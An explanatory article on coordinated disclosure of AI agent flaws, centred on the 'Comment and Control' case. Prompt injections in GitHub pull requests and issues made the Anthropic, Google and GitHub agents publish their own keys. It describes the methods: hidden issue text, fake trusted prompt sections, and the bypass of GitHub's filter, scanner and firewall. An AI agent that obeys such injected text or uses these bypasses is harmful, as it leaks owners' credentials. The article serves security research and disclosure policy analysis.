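# Disclosure of AI agent vulnerabilities: silent vendors and parallel discoveries

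## What is an AI agent vulnerability, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or send messages. Companies sell agents that review code, sort email and browse the web, which exposes them to text written by strangers. An AI agent vulnerability is a weakness that lets one of those strangers make the agent do something its owner never authorised, such as give away a password. Security researchers who find such a weakness mostly follow coordinated disclosure, a routine the software industry developed long before language models. They tell the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish their findings.

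The disclosure routine exists so that people who depend on a product can learn that it was unsafe, and what to do about it, before attackers can use that knowledge. It suits agents less well than browsers and operating systems because of how agents work.

### A model inside a harness

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, including requests for action such as "run this command". The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions. It also holds the permissions and approval rules, which set which commands may run, which files the agent may open, and when a person must approve an action. If nobody checks each step, the harness is the security boundary. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* makes this point with the example of a code-review agent.

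Programmers propose changes to a shared project by submitting a pull request, which contains the edits and a description. On a public project, anyone can submit one. Suppose the project's owners have an agent read and comment on each new pull request, and the agent runs on a machine that also holds access keys. A stranger submits a pull request whose description looks like a bug report but contains a few commands. The agent tries to run them, the harness approves them because they look harmless, and the agent posts the output, including the keys, on the public thread. Elad Meged of Novee Security ran this attack against three vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, and Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. Researchers published an attack of the same type on GitHub agents in April 2026.

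The stranger's description is a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. The programmer and writer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, points out that a database engine treats commands and stored data as different things. A programmer can send the two separately, and the engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's pull request all reach it as one run of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts which token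 comes next. Developers can mark the outside text, train the model to give it less weight, or add a filter, and each of these makes a successful attack less likely. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and he advises them to limit what a model can do once an attack succeeds.

Whether a fooled model can leak anything depends on the system around it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can send information out. The code-review agent meets all three because it holds keys, reads the pull request and can post to the comment thread. The outgoing route can be hard to spot. Meged told Help Net Security that by the last round of his tests on Anthropic's workflow,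 he was recovering secrets with no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes and no logs.

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing, and Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. That protects the data but leaves the model just as easy to fool. The conditions also do not cover every kind of harm, since an agent that can run commands can damage files without sending data anywhere.

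### Where the fault lies

Meged described prompt injection as "just the delivery mechanism" and said the real vulnerabilities were in the harness. That seems right for his own findings, but reports about agents in general describe several kinds of fault, and what a vendor can do about a report depends largely on the kind. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a report a day on flaws in AI tools in August 2025, including examples of every kind. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen reports.

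Some agent vulnerabilities are ordinary coding errors in the harness or in a tool attached to it. Anthropic's filesystem server, which gives a model access to files in permitted folders, tested a path by checking whether it began with the permitted folder's name, so a neighbouring folder whose name started with the same characters would pass. A programmer can see the mistake in the code, demonstrate it without a language model, and fix it in a few lines.

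Other reports concern an unsafe trust decision, where the harness works as its designers intended but the design rests on a bad assumption. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve most commands, but its designers had exempted a few, including network-lookup tools that seem harmless but can send data to an attacker's server. GitHub Copilot could edit a settings file that controlled its own approvals. In Meged's pull-request example, approving a harmless-looking command and publishing a review are each reasonable, but the combination is unsafe when the review contains the command's output. Vendors and researchers often disagree about whether such behavior is a vulnerability or a design choice. Willison's impression was that the reports vendors left unfixed after 90 or 120 days were mostly those where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

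A vulnerability can also come from the model itself. Jules, a coding agent from Google, could take instructions from Unicode characters that a person looking at the same page would not see. This weakness came from Gemini, the underlying model. Google could filter out those characters, but it could not point to a faulty line of code that explains why the model follows a stranger's instructions.

Whether a problem is called a "flaw" or a "vulnerability" determines which channel will accept a report of it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Security professionals use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for software security threats. A model's susceptibility to attack is a flaw in the broad sense. Most serious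 reports describe a combination of a susceptible model, which gives the attacker a way in, and a weakness in the harness, which allows the attacker to do damage.

### The steps of coordinated disclosure

The standard account of how software flaws are disclosed comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *CVD Guide* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedy. CERT/CC adapted its list of phases from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111 and cautions that they can recur or happen out of order.

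Disclosure begins when the researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor's security contact or its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope, and explains how to reproduce it. Both sides then keep the flaw secret until publication. This period of secrecy is called an embargo. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends its reports only to whoever will develop the fix. Project Zero (2019) found that sharing reports more widely under embargo led to more risk of leaks and slower patches.

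The vendor's staff then triage the report. They try to reproduce the fault, decide whether it is genuine, and rank it against the others in the queue. If the vendor declines to fix it, Project Zero stops treating the report as a vulnerability and publishes the details, reasoning that a bug with no security significance needs no secrecy. Project Zero says this practice has led vendors to assess its reports much more carefully.

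The flaw then usually receives a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security-response teams maintains. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or a victim's click, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10, and a score of 9.0 or higher counts as critical. Google's advisory on a flaw in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, lists a score of 10.0. The agent failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured when it ran commands. The score measures how bad an attack would be and does not estimate how likely one is.

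The vendor then develops a fix, ideally a patch, and the vulnerability gets a CVE, a public identifier unique to it. The American non-profit MITRE runs the CVE Program with US government funding, and the programme delegates the numbering to several hundred organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many of them are vendors, which number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams and GitHub, which issues numbers for projects on its site when their maintainers ask. MITRE handles products that no other authority covers. A vendor therefore often makes the initial decision on whether a flaw in its own product gets a number, though a researcher can appeal a refusal.

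CVE numbers matter mainly because automated tools rely on them. A vulnerability scanner lists the software and versions on an organisation's computers, checks them against databases of the versions each CVE affects, and raises an alert when it finds a match. Most such scanners don't test how the software behaves, so they miss even a dangerous flaw if it has no record in the database. Some scanners also read other identifiers, such as GitHub's own advisory numbers. Security teams then use CVEs to decide what to patch first. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends starting with the KEV catalogue of vulnerabilities under confirmed exploitation, then ranking the rest by EPSS, a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. Both KEV and EPSS cover only flaws that have a CVE.

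The vendor announces the fix in an advisory, a public notice of what was wrong, which versions it affected and what users should do. The researcher publishes the technical details at the same time or some weeks later, which lets others check that the fix works and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Google has held since 2015 that the first public mention of a vulnerability should include its CVE, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

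### Where the 90 days came from

No law sets the length of the embargo, and for years vendors chose it themselves. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Evans, Grosse and colleagues, writing for Google's security team, complained that companies were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while criminals rediscovered the same flaws. They proposed an upper limit of 60 days for a critical flaw in widely deployed software. After that, they argued, users are better off knowing enough to switch a service off or restrict access to it.

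Project Zero settled on 90 days instead, and in February 2015 Evans, Hawkes and colleagues extended that deadline to the rest of Google. The figure was a compromise between existing policies, and they called it "middle-of-the-road". CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, 120. The results were good. Under the earlier arrangement, many fixes had taken more than six months and some never came. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and disclosed only 95 of them without a patch.

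The custom is now changing. From 2021, Project Zero waited up to 30 days after a fix before publishing, so that users had time to install it. It stopped doing so in November 2026 because attackers with language models can find and exploit bugs quickly, according to Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by contrast, leaves the timeline open-ended by default. Both companies' policies apply to flaws they find in other people's software,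 and neither policy commits the company to a date for fixing or announcing a flaw that an outsider reports in its own agent.

### What the routine takes for granted

These steps assume a product with a fixed version, a fault that anyone can reproduce, and a single owner who can fix it. A coding error in a harness that users download and install generally meets all three assumptions, so the steps should work as they do for any other program. The assumptions hold less well the closer the fault is to the model.

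Advisories, CVE records and scanners all depend on a version number. A command-line agent has one, but an agent that runs on the vendor's servers may not show one to its users, and the vendor can replace its model without users installing anything. Help Net Security reports that even with conventional software, Project Zero struggled to judge whether a bug was fixed when the code did not ship directly to users. For AI products, developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version and the channel through which the user reached it, yet most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

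Being able to reproduce a flaw matters when the vendor triages the report and again when it checks its fix. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with every report to its bounty programme, which is a sensible way to filter out speculative submissions. But models do not respond identically every time, so an injection that worked for the researcher may fail when the vendor tries it, and a few failed attempts after a change do not prove that the change worked. CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds. Reproduction is less of a problem when the flaw is in the harness, because a researcher can often show that the harness would permit the dangerous action whenever the model requested it. When the flaw is the model's own susceptibility, the researcher may only be able to report a success rate over many attempts.

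An AI agent often has no single owner. One company trains the model, another may build the harness, a third party may write a tool, and the customer decides which keys the agent can access. Willison argues that vendors can do nothing to protect users who start combining tools themselves. Even where each vendor owns its whole product, several products that share no code can have the same design weakness. Each product would then need its own CVE number, and the private report, which is meant for whoever develops the fix, would need to go to several developers. Longpre and colleagues found that developers do not pass reports on to one another by default, so the person who discovered the flaw has to notify each affected developer separately.

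## What happened when three vendors were told of the same attack?

In October 2025, security engineer Aonan Guan told Anthropic that a stranger could make its code-review agent publish the keys it held. He later showed that agents from Google and from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had the same weakness. All three companies paid him. None had issued a CVE or an advisory when he made the attack public on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

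Guan named the attack "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers from which criminals direct hijacked computers. He found it in Anthropic's product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try it on the others. Most of what is known about the vendors' replies comes from his post *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which quotes them. Two other sources support parts of his account. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings, and Anthropic's public documentation contains a sentence very close to the reply he attributes to the company.

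### One pattern in three products

The three agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for projects hosted on GitHub. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file listing the events that start a job and the job's steps. An event can be a new pull request, a comment, or a new issue (a bug report or request, which anyone can usually post on a public project). The job runs on a temporary machine, using keys that the maintainers supply. For an agent, these usually include a key for paid access to the model and a token for reading or changing the project.

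The attack works like Meged's on code-review agents, but the attacker can put the text in an issue as well as in a pull request. The agent publishes the stolen keys where it normally publishes its work. Everything happens inside GitHub, so the attacker needs no server.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which examines pull requests for vulnerabilities and comments on them, had few defenses against the attack. Its harness inserted the pull request's title into the prompt unchanged, set no limit on the tools the model could use, and gave the model's commands access to every key on the machine. The agent posted the stolen keys as though they were a security finding. They also appeared in the job's log, which few maintainers read.

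Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues. The researchers added text that looked like a trusted section of the prompt, and the agent posted its own key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code when a developer assigns an issue to it, was much better defended. GitHub had built a filter to keep keys away from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch tokens in outgoing code, and a firewall. Guan got past all three and recovered four credentials. The filter protected only the process that ran the command and left the keys in neighbouring processes. The scanner recognised tokens only in their usual form. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub because the agent delivers its work there. Guan also put his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a developer would have seen only a harmless request.

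Guan argues that the attack does not exploit an error in how these programs read text, since the agents are supposed to read titles and issues. That seems right about the injection but is less convincing about the rest of the attack, because someone at each company chose which commands the agent could run and which keys it could access.

### Who was exposed

GitHub's default settings limit the damage. Outsiders normally submit pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the project, and GitHub withholds the project's keys from jobs those pull requests start. Guan acknowledges this and adds that some projects override the default.

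The sample workflow in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the documentation for the review agent, does not override it. A project that copied the sample unchanged should have been safe from strangers, but not from someone who already had permission to create branches. Anthropic also recommends a setting that requires a maintainer to approve every outside contributor's job before it runs.

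However, the default covers only pull requests from forks, so it does not protect against the Gemini attack, which arrived through issues. The Copilot attack also came through an issue, but a developer had to assign that issue to the agent. With the other two products, the workflow could start the agent automatically.

Nobody seems to have counted the projects that were vulnerable to any of these attacks. The number could be small even with Anthropic's high severity score.

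### How each vendor responded

Guan reported the first finding through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for others. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens, and he confirmed that it could. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then raised the CVSS severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, both in the critical range, and paid $100 in November 2025. Anthropic told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but it blocked the command he had used and revised the security section of its documentation.

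A critical score and that reply are compatible: a vendor can agree that an attack is severe and still hold that customers should have kept strangers' text away from the product. The $100 is harder to square with the score. Google paid $1,337 for an attack of the same kind. (The Next Web calls Google's payment undisclosed, but both Guan and SecurityWeek give the figure.)

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as "Informative", a label for reports that need no action. Its staff said the problem was a known issue without significant security risk, but also that they could not reproduce it. A company that cannot reproduce an attack has a weak basis for saying it already knows about it. Perhaps the staff knew that one process could read another's keys but could not get the whole attack to run.

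Guan answered with evidence from Copilot's code. He had worked out how the filter operated and which keys it was meant to remove, so he could show that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft and failed. This did not depend on getting a model to misbehave on request. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation", said it was exploring further restrictions, and thanked Guan for having "sparked some great internal discussions".

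The table compares the three cases. The months for Google's case and for the report to GitHub come only from VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, and are less certain than the other dates.

| | Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | Google, Gemini CLI Action | GitHub, Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | October 2025 | October–November 2025 | February 2026 |
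| Reply | Accepted the report; said the product was not designed to withstand prompt injection | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue that staff could not reproduce, then reopened it |
| Severity | CVSS 9.3, raised to 9.4 (critical) | No published score | No published score; at first "not a significant security risk" in substance |
| Bounty | $100, November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, March 2026 |
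| Change | Blocked one command; revised the documentation | Added cautionary instructions to the prompt | None announced; "exploring" restrictions |
| Public notice by 15 April 2026 | No CVE or advisory; a general warning in the documentation | No CVE or advisory | No CVE or advisory |

About six months passed between the report to Anthropic and Guan's post, twice the 90 days that Project Zero allows. The delay may be partly because the attack worked on several products. A detailed post about Anthropic's agent in November would have given attackers a good idea of what to try on Copilot, and GitHub apparently did not hear about that vulnerability until February. Anthropic could have given its own customers a much less detailed warning any time after it confirmed the report.

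### What the changes left open

After his post appeared, Guan told SecurityWeek what he thought of two of the changes. Google had added "guardrail prompts" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it reads anything else. Guan thought the threat was the same because the agent still had the same tools. Extra instructions may well make the model harder to fool, but they do not limit what happens if someone succeeds. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to build in that limit.

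Anthropic's change restricted the agent only slightly. It blocked a command that lists the programs running on a machine, but Guan points out that other commands reach the same keys. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, although an attacker would have to rewrite the injected text. He had not attempted a full bypass, so his claim about this product is untested.

A credential leak in Claude Code Action, a sibling of the review agent, makes the prediction more plausible, because there too Anthropic had closed one route to the keys and left another open. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands without the keys in their environment but did not apply the same protection to the tool that reads files. Microsoft's researchers found that this tool could open a system file containing the model key.

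In version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed the leak by blocking access to the sensitive files. The review agent runs Claude Code, so the fix may also protect it wherever it uses that version or a later one.

Guan would replace the list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones. A blocklist only works if the developer thinks of every dangerous command. With an allowlist, the developer names the few commands the job requires, and the harness refuses everything else. He suggests treating an agent like a new employee and asking which tools and keys the role needs. An agent that reviews code may not need to run shell commands. But an agent with fewer tools can do less, and a vendor selling a general-purpose agent cannot know which tools each customer will want.

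Anthropic asks customers in its documentation to supply the missing protection themselves. The review agent "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests). That is an odd restriction for a security product, but the agent can still be useful on trusted code, since a trusted colleague can write a vulnerability by accident. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* presents these reviews as a way to catch vulnerabilities before code reaches production. The restriction rules out using the agent on code from strangers, where a maintainer might most want a second opinion.

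### Users who stayed on an old version

A workflow that uses somebody else's action has to specify which copy of the action's code to run. It can follow a branch and fetch the newest code for every job, or it can pin the action, which means naming one saved state of the code and using that until a maintainer edits the workflow. Many security teams pin actions so that an attacker who takes over the action's repository cannot slip new code into their jobs.

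Anthropic's sample workflow follows the main branch, so projects that copied it would have received the update that blocked the command the next time the job ran. Their maintainers may not have known that anything had changed. Projects that had pinned an earlier copy, which is a sensible precaution, kept the unrestricted agent. According to The Next Web, Guan complains that these users may never learn they are exposed, because there is no CVE or advisory to alert their scanners or security teams.

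Writing the notice would have been slightly awkward because the review agent's GitHub page lists no published releases, so Anthropic could not have told customers to upgrade to a numbered version. It could instead have identified the commit (the saved state of the code) that contained the change, as Guan does in his post, and asked everyone to update to that commit or a later one.

The warning in the documentation is a poor substitute for telling users about the attack. Prospective customers can usefully learn from it that the agent does not resist prompt injection, but someone who installed the agent months earlier has little reason to read the page again. The warning also omits the fact that a researcher had extracted keys from the agent.

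Users who received the change automatically also needed a notice, because blocking a command does not cancel a key that an attacker has already copied. A normal advisory for a flaw like this would tell customers to replace their keys and check old pull requests and logs for signs of theft. The same applies to Copilot, where users rely on GitHub to update most of the software that runs the agent. Guan advised Copilot's users to check whether issues they had already assigned to the agent contained hidden text, which GitHub could have advised in March.

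There is no public evidence that anybody stole keys this way before Guan's post. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities of this kind, but its examples are mostly researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft gives firmer evidence of attempted attacks, because its team began investigating after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories. This doesn't show that any theft succeeded, though a theft through a log could go unnoticed for a long time.

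### The notices that came afterwards

Google published an advisory for the same Gemini action on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) credits Meged and a second researcher, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, and covers two other faults, so it was not a response to Guan. In automated jobs, Gemini CLI had trusted settings files in whatever folder it was working on, including folders containing an outsider's files. In a mode that approves actions without asking, it had also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands.

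The new version enforces that list, which might stop some attacks like Guan's on projects where the list is strict. It would not help if the permitted tools are enough to publish a key.

Google's advisory named the affected and fixed versions, explained that the action normally runs the latest Gemini CLI, and told users who had pinned a version to upgrade and audit their workflows. Guan's findings never received an advisory like this. Google also moved quickly. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* dates Pillar's initial report to 16 April and its full demonstration to 20 April, so Google published at most eight days after the initial report, although it may already have been working on Meged's.

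The CVE took another two months. Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), dated 24 June, describes only the settings-file fault. A scanner that compares version numbers would still flag copies with either fault, because the same releases fix both. Also on 24 June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment recording no known exploitation.

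Anthropic issued notices for related products over the summer:

- GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026), published on 10 June, concerns a configuration file that an attacker could place in a pull request to run code and steal keys. Its severity score is 5.3. GitHub's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) followed on 16 July and gives 1.0.74 as the fixed version.
- The CVE record *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June with a score of 6.0, concerns a website that Claude Code could contact without asking, including pages that an attacker controlled. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* connects it to research presented at the Black Hat security conference.

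None of these notices covers Guan's findings, and it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic or GitHub has published one that does since April. Low severity cannot explain the silence, because Anthropic gave public identifiers to flaws it scored at 5.3 and 6.0 but had given none to one it scored at 9.4. The two lower scores use CVSS version 4.0 and the 9.4 may not, so the exact size of the gap means little. Missing version numbers might explain why there was no notice for Anthropic's review agent, but not why there was none for Guan's finding in Google's Gemini action, which had numbered releases.

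The flaws that got notices were easy to describe as mistakes, such as a list that the harness ignored or a file it should not have trusted. Anthropic and GitHub, by contrast, described Guan's findings as consequences of how their products were built. That distinction fits most of the record, but Copilot is harder to classify because GitHub had built a filter to protect those keys and it did not work.

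## Which reports do AI vendors say they accept?

Most AI vendors either have no channel for vulnerability reports or have a disclosure policy that doesn't mention AI. The companies behind the best-known agents do mention it, and they generally accept reports of an agent leaking a user's data, but not of a model merely following a stranger's instructions. Their policies also state what a researcher must keep secret and whether the company promises not to sue.

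### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Piao, Li and Woods drew the vendors from nine of the research firm Gartner's product lists for software buyers, which covered model providers, coding assistants, chatbot platforms and data-science tools. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (a standard place for a website to give its security contact), on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and then checked the vendor's own site.

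The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36% of the sample. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. The researchers may have missed some channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) explicitly addressed AI security. The team divided what these vendors had written about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two authors independently coded a random 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect). One author then coded the rest.

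The study's figures for particular attacks are based on far fewer cases. Policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times and accepted it in 10 of those mentions (71%). They accepted jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, in 3 of 11 mentions (27%). They accepted hallucination, where a model makes things up, in 1 of 7 (14%), although the paper's introduction gives 17%.

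At most ten of the 264 vendors, under 4%, named prompt injection among the reports they accept, so the 71% does not mean that most AI vendors welcome such reports.

Vendors were more consistent when their policies described the damage instead of the technique. Piao and colleagues counted 32 mentions of harms such as unauthorised access or loss of system integrity, and vendors accepted 29 (91%). All 17 mentions of data access and authorisation were in scope. A prompt injection that steals customer data can be described either way, so a researcher is probably better off starting the report with the data theft than with the injection.

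Eight vendors excluded AI reports for lack of evidence of a real security impact, and seven because they regarded the reported behaviour as normal for a model. Five said the results could not be reproduced, and two said there was nothing to patch.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 (17%) proactive because these vendors gave researchers some guidance on AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, encouraged such reports and explained their criteria. Another 29 added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

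In the study, 115 vendors (44%) are silent, meaning they have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI. They may still accept reports about AI under their general terms.

The other 103 vendors (39%) are restrictive. That is a harsh name for most of them, since 96 are the vendors with no channel at all, and some of those may be young companies that have not set one up. Only seven refused AI reports outright. (The totals do not quite reconcile: 46 proactive vendors and seven refusers make 53, five more than the 48 that supposedly mentioned AI.)

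In the study, a "silent" policy is one that doesn't mention AI. The term doesn't refer to silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without telling users. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a silent policy but published an advisory about an attack that ran code through prompt injection. Anthropic was among the nine most encouraging vendors but had issued no CVE or advisory for Guan's finding when he published it.

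### The largest programmes

The survey's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and several of the large programmes have changed since. In May 2026, Anthropic adopted its current bounty terms, closed an older, unpaid programme and directed those reports to the bounty. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its existing security bounty, for harm that might not count as a security vulnerability. *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes Google's dedicated AI programme as an extension of its earlier programme for abuse.

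Microsoft's products fall under two programmes. GitHub handles reports about Copilot's coding agent and command-line tool, but sends researchers to Microsoft for Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor. The table gives GitHub's terms because Microsoft's current terms are unconfirmed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flaws that qualify | Flaws in code and infrastructure, with a working proof of concept | Prompt injection that causes harm or leaks data at least half the time | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data | Prompt injection that crosses a permission boundary or skips a required approval |
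| Main exclusions | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code that stays inside the sandbox | Content problems, which users report inside the product | Influence on Copilot's output alone; changes the user approved |
| Secrecy | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | Until OpenAI authorises release; target of 90 days | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| First reply | Three business days | Aims for three business days | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
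| Legal protection | No legal action over good-faith research | Safe harbour, including for research on model issues | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic's bounty terms do not mention prompt injection, but they contain several rules about agents. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and another program then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible. It still welcomes reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's approval prompt, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is working on a broader fix. It ranks flaws in its GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless they affect a more important asset.

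Under another rule, Anthropic can pay a $100 bounty for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. This would explain the $100 that Guan received, but the text of the rule dates from six months after that payment, so the rule may not have existed at the time.

GitHub wants reports about Copilot's coding agent to show that the agent reached something outside the one repository its environment is limited to, or made changes without the required review. GitHub expects text written by strangers to influence the agent, and it doesn't reward reports that show only this influence.

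Google once classed much of this as abuse, separate from security. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, and describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", needing safeguards around a feature that stays switched on. An agent that reads strangers' email can fit both descriptions, because reading email is its purpose but a particular way of exploiting it can still be a loophole. Under Google's AI programme, one panel considers every reward and pays the highest amount available under either heading, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI can also move a report between its two programmes. Both arrangements reduce what a researcher loses by choosing the wrong label, because company staff can correct it.

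### Secrecy and legal protection

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask researchers to wait for permission before publishing. OpenAI aims to give it within 90 days of receiving the report. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving permission. If its policy is taken literally, a researcher whose report Anthropic never resolves would have to stay quiet indefinitely. Project Zero's deadline was meant to solve this problem.

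Anthropic doesn't allow researchers to tell a third party about a flaw in its product without permission, but they may report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also asks them to send a separate report to each affected AI company. A researcher could therefore tell Google that its agent leaks keys, but would need Anthropic's permission to add that Claude does the same.

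The promised response times cover only the first reply. Anthropic commits to acknowledging a report within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for the same in its policy on assigning CVEs. Both promise to investigate and to fix confirmed flaws, but they use phrases such as "promptly" and "in a timely manner" instead of setting a deadline. Many vendors offer less. Piao and colleagues found response commitments in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and 31% of those that did not.

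Researchers who test someone else's system can face a lawsuit or a criminal complaint, so many programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* offers vendors two standard statements, one for traditional security research and one for research on AI systems.

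Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who follow its policy, but it decides for itself whether they acted in good faith. The promise does not cover anyone who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure. It is less clear how far it protects someone who tests an agent with prompt injections, because the policy leaves "adversarial testing of our models" outside its scope. OpenAI explicitly extends its safe harbour to research on model issues, even though its security bounty does not pay for them.

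A vendor can only give up its own right to sue. Agents routinely connect to other companies' services, but Anthropic's policy excludes systems that belong to third parties. OpenAI requires researchers who test such connections to obey the other company's terms. A researcher who plants a malicious message in an email service to test an agent may need to check the rules of both the email provider and the agent's vendor.

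### One theft, four programmes

Suppose a user asks an agent to read new messages, and a stranger has hidden instructions in one of them. The agent collects private data from the user's account and sends it to the stranger without asking for approval. A researcher tries the attack ten times, using only her own accounts, and it works four times.

Google's programme fits the case best. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes one of Google's examples of a qualifying bug, a prompt injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $15,000 for bugs that let an attacker steal sensitive data from its flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 for its other products.

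OpenAI lists the same kind of attack in its Safety Bug Bounty, but requires it to work at least half the time, and this one doesn't. The researcher could look for more reliable wording, or submit the theft to the security bounty, which excludes model behaviour unless it has a "directly verifiable security impact". A theft of private data seems to meet that condition.

The 50% rule makes triage easier but is a poor guide to danger. If each message independently has a 40% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99%. An attacker can also send one message to thousands of people.

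How Anthropic classifies a flaw depends heavily on how the researcher describes it. A report that the harness let private data leave the account without approval describes a flaw in Anthropic's code, but Anthropic could treat a report that the model obeyed a stranger as an issue with model responses, which its bounty excludes. Anthropic requires reproducible steps but sets no minimum success rate.

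Rehberger ran into this ambiguity after he showed that Claude could be made to upload a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classified his report as a "model safety issue" and later acknowledged that such thefts were in scope.

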